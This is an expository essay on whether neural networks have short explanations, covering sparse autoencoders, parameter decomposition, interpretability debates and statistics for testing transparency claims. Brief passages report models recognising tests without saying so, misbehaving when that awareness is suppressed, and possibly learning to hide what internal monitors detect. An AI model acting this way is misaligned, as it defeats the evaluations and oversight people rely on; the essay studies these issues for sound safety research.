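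The formula leaves out the dictionary because it has to be sent only once. At seven bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 patterns with 768 numbers each takes about 134 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so its savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would be too large for the savings ever to offset.

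Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. The shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes, which can appear in several digits. Autoencoders with fewer active features learned something close to whole digits, while those with more learned small fragments.

Counting bits can also prevent needless features. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other. The autoencoder could replace them with three features, "A only", "B only" and "both". This lowers the average number of active features per token from 0.20 to 0.19, an improvement by that measure, but raises the number of bits needed to describe which features are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. A separate feature for "both" does save bits if A and B nearly always occur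 together. When they overlap on 9 percent of tokens, for example, it reduces the description from 0.938 to about 0.6 bits per token.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without considering the others. Otherwise, a reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs.

They also leave out the labels for the features, which are part of what Gauderis and colleagues call the interpretation cost. If each feature had a five-word label from a shared list of 1,024 words, the labels would take 1.25 million bits. That is under 1 percent of the size of the dictionary, but the labels are the part a person has to read, which would take about 35 hours at five seconds per label.

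The number of active features also depends on what researchers count as a feature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that descriptions based on individual neurons are as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. If they are right, much of the apparent complexity of neurons may have come from how researchers looked for circuits.

Methods that favour few active features can also hide steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a method that lets a feature contribute directly to several later layers. In a small logical network whose workings were known, the method replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The explanation matched the network's behaviour but did not show how the network produced it.

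### Dividing up the parameters

Features describe the results of a network's calculations, while its parameters determine how it calculates them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the parameters into components. The components must add up to the original parameters, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many units across several layers. If the method works, a single component contains all the parts that store this fact, and removing that component doesn't affect answers about other subjects.

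They measure simplicity by rank, the number of basic patterns needed to build a component's tables of weights. A table has rank one if multiplying one list of numbers by another produces all its entries, as in a multiplication table. The description length for an input is the sum, over the components it uses, of

log₂ C + α × rank

where C is the total number of components and α is the number of bits used to record how much each pattern contributes.

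This formula determines when to merge two components. Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Each rank-one component takes ten bits to name and eight for its contribution, so an input that uses two of them takes 36 bits. Merging the two into one rank-two component reduces this to 26 bits, but an input that uses only one of them then also takes 26 bits instead of 18. Merging saves bits overall if more than 44 percent of the inputs that use either component use both.

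The result depends on α, which the researcher chooses. If α is zero, the shortest description has a single component, the complete network. If α is very large, every component has rank one.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more functions than it had units.

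An explanation can use few components for each input and still be unfaithful. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which someone invents a separate component for every training input, designed to give the right output for that input alone. They then add one more component so that all the components sum to the original parameters. Each input needs only one component, but the components form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

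To rule this out, the method requires that removing any combination of the components an input supposedly doesn't need leave the output unchanged. In the counterexample, removing only some of these components would disrupt the output. Nobody can test every combination, so a version Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2025 tests random ones. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that disrupt the output most.

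The researchers applied the 2026 version to a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Identifying those 205 takes about 1,400 bits. But counting components makes the description look far shorter than it is, because each component contains at least 1,536 numbers, so 205 of them contain at least 315,000.

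The description is also approximate. Using only the components that mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 12 percent of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded components that drastically changed the output when removed together. The researchers don't think a good explanation has to hold for every combination a search can find, because some exploit random noise, but they don't know how robust it should be.

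They also drew graphs of how strongly the components influence one another. The graphs helped them trace how the model chooses pronouns and closes brackets, but nobody can calculate an output from such a graph without running the model. Under the transparency formula, the graph counts as an explanation only if it still helps a reader predict outputs. But the components were useful for editing the model. The researchers changed one by hand, which changed the emoticons the model predicted.

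### Explaining one weight at a time

The individual weights in sparse networks may already be simple enough to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Gao and colleagues' sparse Python network, a sparse and an ordinary network from Drori, and another ordinary language model, Pythia-70m.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

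To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply could undo at most 25 percent. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would undo all the damage without explaining anything. They then tested the best rule for each weight on text that the language model hadn't been given.

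| Network | Weights whose rule passed on one new sample | Weights whose rule passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a reliable rule. The true share may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. For example, a rule could not be "this weight matters when the text is about a person."

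Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that these rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. A reader who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still can't tell which predictions it makes more likely. One unit that responds to numbers had nine nonzero incoming weights, with different rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. To predict the unit's activation, a reader would also need to know the size and sign of each weight and how the unit combines them.

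Short explanations of single weights can also add up to a long explanation of the network. A sparse network has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. At ten words per weight, explaining 50,000 weights would take 500,000 words, the length of several novels, and that would not include how the weights work together.

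## Whether capable systems must have long explanations

A pessimist about transparency thinks that the most capable systems have no short explanation for researchers to find. The argument has four premises:

1. The world contains a great deal of detail that nobody can summarise.
2. A capable system stores much of this detail.
3. A person can't fully predict the system without the same detail.
4. No person can hold that much detail in mind.

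Therefore, no person can hold in mind an explanation that fully predicts a capable system.

For example, suppose an assistant knows the birthdays of a million people. It gives logged-in users any birthday they ask for and refuses everyone else. Specifying one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits, and knowing one person's birthday barely helps to predict another's. A reader who wants to predict every answer therefore needs a list of about 8.5 million bits, which hardly anyone could memorise.

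### What the counting result covers

The best support for the first premise is the counting argument. Every code shortens fewer than one string in 2ᵏ by more than k bits, because there are so few short descriptions. The same holds for systems that answer yes or no, because a table of their answers is a string of bits.

The argument gives every possible function equal weight, but a trained network is far from a random choice among them. A yes-or-no function of thirty binary digits has a table of about 1.07 billion bits. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has only 32 million bits of parameters, about 3 percent of the table's length, so it can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

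Training narrows the choice further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, meaning that the process behind a set of observations takes fewer bits to describe than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and a starting position reproduce every later position of an ideal pendulum. Training data come from a world with many such regularities, and a network does well on new examples only to the extent that it has learned some of them. A network can memorise random labels, but they contain no regularity that it could apply to new examples.

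Good performance on new inputs is therefore evidence that a network has a much shorter description than its table of answers, but that description may still be too long for a person. If a network's file takes a trillion bits and its shortest description takes a billion, the description is still as long as 125 million characters of text. The counting result applies more directly to facts that are close to random, such as the birthdays.

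### Tangled code and laptops

A system's procedure could also be too complicated to explain, even if the system stored few facts. Wei Dai, a programmer, raised this objection in 2018 when Daniel Filan proposed mechanistic transparency. Dai had once rewritten a data-compression routine because he couldn't find the cause of a bug in it. The new code was easier to understand but significantly slower. Dai guessed that if a network with human-level abilities were trained only to be capable, its pseudocode would have so many interacting modules that no team could understand it. Training a network to be both capable and understandable would be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

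Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2020 that the work would cost too much. Despite a lot of training in computer science, Shah didn't understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though engineers design laptops to be understandable and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, advantages that neural networks lack. Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. Later studies would be cheaper, but Shah expected the effort to grow faster than the size of the network.

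Filan answered that no single person has to understand a whole laptop. A manufacturer needs people who understand each subsystem and people who understand how the subsystems fit together. On this view, the reader in the transparency formula can be a team, so the limit on what one person can hold in mind doesn't matter. Shah replied that descriptions of subsystems always leave something out, and the omissions can hide problems. Programmers presumably understand all the code they write, and it still has bugs.

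### Explaining one kind of behaviour

People often want to predict only one aspect of what a system does. To predict whether the birthday assistant will refuse, a reader needs only "refuses unless the user has logged in", which takes 296 bits. The test then becomes

Pr[ H(E, x, t) ≠ q(M(x)) ] ≤ ε

where q reduces each output to "answers" or "refuses". This reply concedes that full prediction requires the detail but denies that people need full prediction.

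A narrow explanation can still be wrong because of something elsewhere in the system. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reader replied with a version of the argument from detail, saying that reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and a human can't hold all of it. Learning only the detail relevant to one question wouldn't be enough either, because to be certain of the answer, a person would also have to show that no hidden structure in the network overrides it.

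Filan had described such a case in 2020. A system might behave differently once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers couldn't include the factors in a test, but someone might find them years later. For a reader who can look up the number, however, this exception adds only 38 characters to the explanation: "unless it sees the factors of RSA-2048". Hidden structure makes an explanation hard to find and verify without necessarily making it long.

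The reply to Gao also argues that people probably couldn't get close to certainty in practice. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for one that researchers remove. Another is negative heads, attention components that make the network's eventual answer less likely. Both make it hard to judge a component's contribution by removing it.

Narrow explanations may also fail to combine. A mathematician who read Gao's essay asked whether small sets of data could together cover everything relevant, with a valid explanation for each set but none for the whole. If so, a reader would have to learn every explanation and know when each one applies.

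*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of inputs matters too. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. If D leaves those situations out, the explanation may be short only because it omits what people most need to know.

### Looking up the details

A reader who needs exact birthdays can look them up in a register. The explanation "gives the person's birthday if the user has logged in" stays the same length however many people the register lists. On this reply, predicting the system still requires the birthdays, but the reader doesn't have to remember them. A tester would have to count the register as one of the reader's tools.

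Looking things up works only if the network's stored facts are separate from the procedure that uses them. Filan had some hope that they would be. People find it hard to say how they recognise a laptop by sight, but taking recognition for granted, they can much more easily describe how they play Tetris or even Go. Most of an explanation's length might then come from perception, and the planning could be simple.

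Another participant in the 2020 discussion objected that real intelligent systems consist mostly of tricks for saving computation, which a simple theory of intelligence would leave out. Filan replied that such tricks can have a mathematical structure of their own, as they often do in the study of algorithms. Neither had evidence from a large network.

An explanation can also be long without requiring anyone to read much of it. Suppose its first page summarises 100 others, each of those summarises 100 more, and each of those summarises 100 detailed pages. The explanation has a million detailed pages, but a reader can reach any of them by reading three summaries. This helps when the answer is on one page, but not when it depends on thousands of pages.

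Some tools generate the relevant part of an explanation only when someone asks for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that people can understand, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

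These descriptions help people notice what a model is doing, but they don't meet the transparency formula's standard. The tool can describe an activation only after the model has processed the input, so a reader can't use the description to predict the answer beforehand.

### Whether networks have to be tangled

Filan replied to Dai that developers could train networks to be understandable by penalising, during training, some simple mathematical quantity that tends to make networks hard to understand. Filan therefore denied that a capable network must be tangled, but did not deny that a tangled network would be hard to understand.

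The early evidence was weak. Filan cited a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can imitate them. Shah pointed out that on the most realistic task, recognising certain speech sounds, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree only 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filan also cited a finding that many different models can perform about equally well, which suggested that some of them might be easy to understand. Shah compared this to inferring that some NBA players must be short because there are so many of them, and Filan agreed that the inference didn't hold. Weight-sparse transformers have since provided better evidence that training can make circuits smaller, although this takes much more computation.

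Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than researchers believed. For years, a standard example of tangling was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of room. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence.

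Cammarata retrained the image network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent of the new network's were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

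Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the other 2 to 4 percent. Some jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata says these results are preliminary and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

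If Cammarata is right, Dai's worry about tangled code is much weaker, but the argument from detail remains. Short explanations add up, as they do with single weights. At ten words for each of a neuron's two poles, a million neurons would need 20 million words.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the systems that matter. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable complexity class. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids, other tools and concise explanations.

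The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. A concept that people can learn with effort, such as a new chess strategy, isn't alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the idea on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any sufficiently intelligent being can similarly understand any other. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true and leave the complexity class for others to define. They say that if someone refuted even the weak version, researchers in their field should consider working on something else.

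Under the conjecture, limited human memory need not prevent people from understanding a network, because they can use tools. The conjecture also covers only what is "important", which excludes details such as individual birthdays. But the comparison with computers gives no reason to expect short explanations. A slow computer can run any program a fast one can, but it may take millions of years to finish. Similarly, people might be able to understand every network in principle and still need explanations too long to read in a lifetime.

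### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Gao accepts that fully understanding networks may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify trying. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values, which reveals only a little each time. When they switch to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing inside, they may find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when a network's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example about whether it is scheming. Developers who understand why a safety method works would also have a better idea of when it might fail on future systems.

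Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. One test replaces a network's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and checks whether the network still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise, so researchers rely on weaker tests. A 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while sparse networks need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. Gao notes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers trained the sparse networks to be interpretable.

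Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), responds to the sceptical view that explanations must grow with the complexity of systems until they become useless. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep studying networks, but it doesn't refute any of the pessimist's premises. Researchers can measure every part of a network and still lack a short description of it. Biologists have learned a great deal without being able to predict everything an organism does.

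In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes progress on this ambitious work, by the team and others, as disappointing. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The team now chooses tasks with clear feedback and tries simple methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning. One task it suggests is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

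That task tests prediction of one kind of behaviour. Someone who holds the pragmatic position can therefore accept all four premises, because they don't aim for full prediction. As an example of what partial understanding can achieve, the team cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

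Some who side with Gao worry that such methods are limited. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, the model may learn to hide what the signal detects. Developers who understand the cause of a problem might be able to fix it without encouraging the model to hide it.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had long aimed to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now puts more weight on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour by their models, often by finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less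 useful for monitoring.

These reasons concern what safety work needs now, not whether complete explanations exist. Google DeepMind's disappointment with ambitious work is stronger evidence that complete explanations are hard to find with current methods than that the shortest ones are long, because even a short explanation can be very hard to find.

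## Whether transparency claims become measurable

To settle whether capable systems have short explanations, researchers would have to measure explanation length. They would need a procedure that gives similar results when different people use it, and evidence that it measures what it is supposed to.

### Structural, subjective and performance-based definitions

In 2020, Filan sorted definitions by the facts needed to apply them. The aim was to define words such as "agent" and "belief" well enough for developers to recognise a dangerous system before releasing it. A structural definition relies on facts that are easy to find out before the system runs. A subjective definition relies on an observer's beliefs or preferences about the system, and a performance-based definition relies on facts available only once the system is running. Filan wanted structural definitions because beliefs and preferences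 are hard to measure and a running system may already be doing harm.

Filan rejected a definition that counts a system as an agent if people can't usefully predict it mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it pursues a goal. Explanation length is similarly subjective, because it depends on what a reader can predict, and performance-based, because the tester needs the system's outputs to score the predictions. The need for outputs is the smaller problem, since testers can usually compute them before anyone relies on the system. Shah replied to Filan that many interpretability methods also compute a network's outputs, and guessed that by "running" Filan meant acting in the real world.

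Filan described two ways to turn a subjective definition into a procedure. The trivial way is to ask someone. "X is frightening if you are scared of it" becomes "X is frightening if the nearest person says they are scared of it". Anyone can check this, but it doesn't help the person asked decide whether to be scared. The better way is to work out which beliefs the circumstances justify. Filan's example is temperature, which physicists can define by how a system's energy changes with its entropy. Filan counts this definition as subjective, presumably because entropy can depend on what an observer knows. But one can also measure temperature by putting a thermometer in contact with the system and reading the scale once the two reach equilibrium. For a rational observer, both definitions give the same temperature for almost all systems.

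*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) calls one system interpretable by another on a given input if each observed step of the first closely matches a step of the second. The degree of interpretability is the share of inputs for which this holds. Nobody can make this comparison when the second system is a person, because people can recognise a handwritten 4 as a corner crossed by a stroke, or as a stroke plus a cross, and often don't notice how they did it. Pan and Zhang therefore fall back on showing a user how each unit responds to sample images and asking whether the unit matches a meaningful concept.

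A prediction test is more like a thermometer, because the reader's answers can be wrong. Physics explains why a thermometer's reading matches the definition of temperature in terms of energy and entropy, but there is no comparable theory for choosing the reader whose predictions should measure transparency.

### Agreement between testers

Two testers who use the same explanation, inputs and kind of reader should find similar error rates, apart from chance. Testers who each look for their own explanation may report different lengths. If one team needs 400 words and another needs 250, the results don't conflict, and the shortest explanation that works is at most 250 words long.

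Researchers often disagree about what to compute. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that there is no agreed score for descriptions of single neurons, and that papers often use different scores without a theoretical justification. Testers will agree on quantities a computer can calculate from the network, such as those of Gauderis and colleagues, but their agreement doesn't show that the quantities reflect how hard the explanation is for people.

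*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple classifier, trained on the activations of a language model with random weights, that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the reviews, but people can easily misread it as showing that the language model works out whether a review is positive. They could make a similar mistake with explanation length by assuming that people who can predict a system know how it works.

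### Why the measure is one-sided

Evidence about explanation length works in only one direction:

1. The explanation length is the length of the shortest explanation that works.
2. If a 200-word explanation works, the shortest one has at most 200 words.
3. If a 200-word explanation fails, another of the same length or shorter may still work.
4. To show that none does, a tester would have to rule out every text of up to 200 words, and there are far too many to try.

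Therefore, a success sets an upper limit on the explanation length, but a failure doesn't set a lower limit.

A tester can support the claim that a system is transparent by producing a short explanation, but failing to produce one is not evidence that the system is opaque. Comparisons have the same problem. To show that system A is more transparent than system B, a tester needs an upper limit on the length of A's shortest explanation and a lower limit on the length of B's. If researchers have explained A in 100 words but have needed 1,000 for B, the reason may be that fewer people have studied B.

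It would be fairer to give one team the same amount of time to explain each system. The result would show which system is easier to explain with current methods, which may be what a buyer wants to know. It still wouldn't show which system has the shorter explanation.

### Lower limits for restricted explanations

Testers can sometimes rule out every explanation of a restricted kind. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examined which parts of an image a digit classifier needs. The classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction. But when all 4.3 billion combinations of values count as possible inputs, the smallest sufficient set has 15 blocks. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that the classifier classifies differently although they match on the blocks a reader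 would still see without that block, so no rule that ignores it can be right about both.

This lower limit holds only for a tester who accepts no errors. If all 4.3 billion inputs are equally common, a rule that ignores the block might be wrong on just one of them. A rule that uses more of the input also doesn't have to be longer. The odd-ones rule uses every digit, and its explanation takes only 144 bits.

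*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* derives lower limits on circuit size from blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, any working circuit needs at least two parts. If a circuit of just b and d works, it is the smallest possible. In experiments on small image networks, some circuits were as small as the limit allowed. The method requires a test under which adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it.

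Finding such limits for large networks may take too long. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied it to questions about single decisions, such as finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, whatever the other features are.

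Suppose a bank gives applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for a long tenancy, and approves anyone with at least 6. For an applicant who has all four, the job and savings alone guarantee approval. No single feature is enough, since the largest is worth only 5 points. For weighted sums like this, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that guarantees approval by adding features from the highest weight down. Other models and questions can be much harder.

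| Question about one decision | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | fast | hard | harder still |
| Does a given set of features guarantee it? | fast | fast | hard |
| How many inputs with given features get a yes? | hard | fast | hard |

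A question is "hard" if, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer it quickly in every case. Neural networks never do better than weighted sums or decision trees, but neither of those two is better than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues note that these are worst-case results and don't claim to measure what people find easy. The results also concern the time needed to find an explanation, not its length. A network's decision may depend on a single feature even if proving this takes a very long search.

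Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is also hard to find a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's output for even one input, and harder to find one that works for all inputs. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, and the problem remains hard even for networks with few layers.

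A fast method can find a circuit in which one part is known to be essential, but the other parts may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a common automatic search, which tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour, is suited to this easier problem. The circuit sizes from such searches are therefore upper limits too. Some trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

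### A fully specified claim

A transparency claim becomes testable when it specifies everything in the formula. For example, a bank might make this claim about a system that decides on loans:

| Part of the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Target system M | version 4 of the loan model, which approves or refuses |
| Explanation E | a fixed text of 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits at eight bits per character |
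| Reader H | loan officers with two years' experience, a calculator and no training in machine learning |
| Time t | one minute per application, with the text at hand |
| Inputs D | a random draw from the applications the bank received in 2026 |
| Error limit ε | 1 percent |

If the claim is true, the system's explanation length under these conditions is at most 9,600 bits. Anyone with access to the system, the applications and some loan officers can repeat the test and possibly refute the claim.

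Suppose the officers predict 300 decisions and get all of them right. If their true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If predictions were wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of getting 300 right in a row would be 4.9 percent. A tester who does so can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. If the tester plans to allow one mistake, the same conclusion requires 473 predictions. Showing that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct predictions in a row, or 500 hours of work at one per minute.

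The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. If a single officer makes all 300, the test measures only that officer's accuracy. Even if 20 randomly chosen officers all reach the required accuracy, up to about 14 percent of officers might still fall short.

Rare failures can go unnoticed. Suppose the system uses a different rule for one application in 1,000, such as those from people over 90. A sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no such applications. The explanation could be wrong about all of them and the claim would still be true, because they account for only a tenth of the errors it allows. A tester who suspects a problem can draw a separate sample from that group, but this doesn't help with groups that nobody has thought of.

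### Inputs unlike those in the test

The 300 predictions support the claim only for inputs drawn from D. If the bank opens a branch in another country, the test provides no statistical guarantee there. Filan gave two reasons to expect the inputs to change. People may alter their behaviour to exploit a system, for example by rewording their applications, and the system's own actions can affect which situations it meets later.

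A circuit checked only on sampled inputs can fail when those inputs change slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compared circuits checked only on sampled images with circuits that a verification program had certified for every slightly altered version of those images. The certified circuits always held up across these alterations, while the others did so in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. For handwritten digits, the certified circuits averaged 16 neurons and took about ten minutes to find, compared with 13 neurons and a third of a second for the others. The guarantees cover only small changes to the images, not new kinds of input.

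### Explanations tuned to the test

A team that tries many explanations can find one that passes by luck. Suppose it writes 100 explanations, each with a true error rate of 1.5 percent, and tests each on its own sample of 300 inputs. Each has about a 1 percent chance of getting a perfect score, so the chance that at least one does is about 66 percent. To avoid this, the team can use one set of inputs to choose an explanation and a new set to test it.

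A search through shorter explanations is less likely to find one that fits the test by luck, because there are fewer of them. If someone searches every text of up to 144 bits for one that fits, about 10,300 correct predictions are enough to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is at most 1 percent. For texts of up to 9,600 bits, the same confidence requires about 662,000.

Explanations can also become tuned to what people like. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Studies that score explanations by users' trust or comprehension may favour methods that confirm what users already expect. If the methods that get published are mainly those with the best scores, other researchers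 will copy them without knowing why they scored well.

Herman suggests producing the most faithful explanation first and simplifying it afterwards. For example, researchers could fit a decision tree with 40 levels, cut it to ten, and measure how much accuracy it lost. A prediction test will show that an explanation is persuasive rather than faithful only on inputs where the system does something readers don't expect, so the test has to include enough of those inputs.

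### Text that only a proxy reader can use

An automatic search for short explanations would probably test them on a language model, so it may find text that is useless to a person. For example, the network for the eight-digit odd-ones task has 81 parameters. A language model that can run code could calculate every answer from a list of these parameters, but a person with ten seconds per input couldn't use the list. The search might also find strange phrases that happen to prompt the right answers from one particular model.

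In both cases, the upper limit is valid only when the language model is the reader. Researchers can check whether it also applies to people by giving human readers a random sample of the explanations that passed. They can also have someone reword an explanation without changing its meaning. If the model's accuracy then drops, it was probably relying on something other than the meaning.

### Comparing systems whose curves cross

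As with the sixteen-digit systems, which of two systems is more transparent can depend on the error limit. Suppose researchers have found the following explanations for two loan models:

| Error limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 words | 150 words |
| 1 percent | 5,000 words | 300 words |

Model A seems more transparent to a customer who wants a rough idea of how a model decides, and model B to an auditor who needs to predict its decisions closely.

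A tester can call one system more transparent than another only at a stated error limit, or over a range of limits where its curve stays lower. The tester should choose the limit before seeing the curves, based on how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Even then, the lengths in the table are only upper bounds on the shortest explanation's length. If someone found a 200-word explanation of model A that met the 1 percent limit, A would have the shorter known explanation in both rows.
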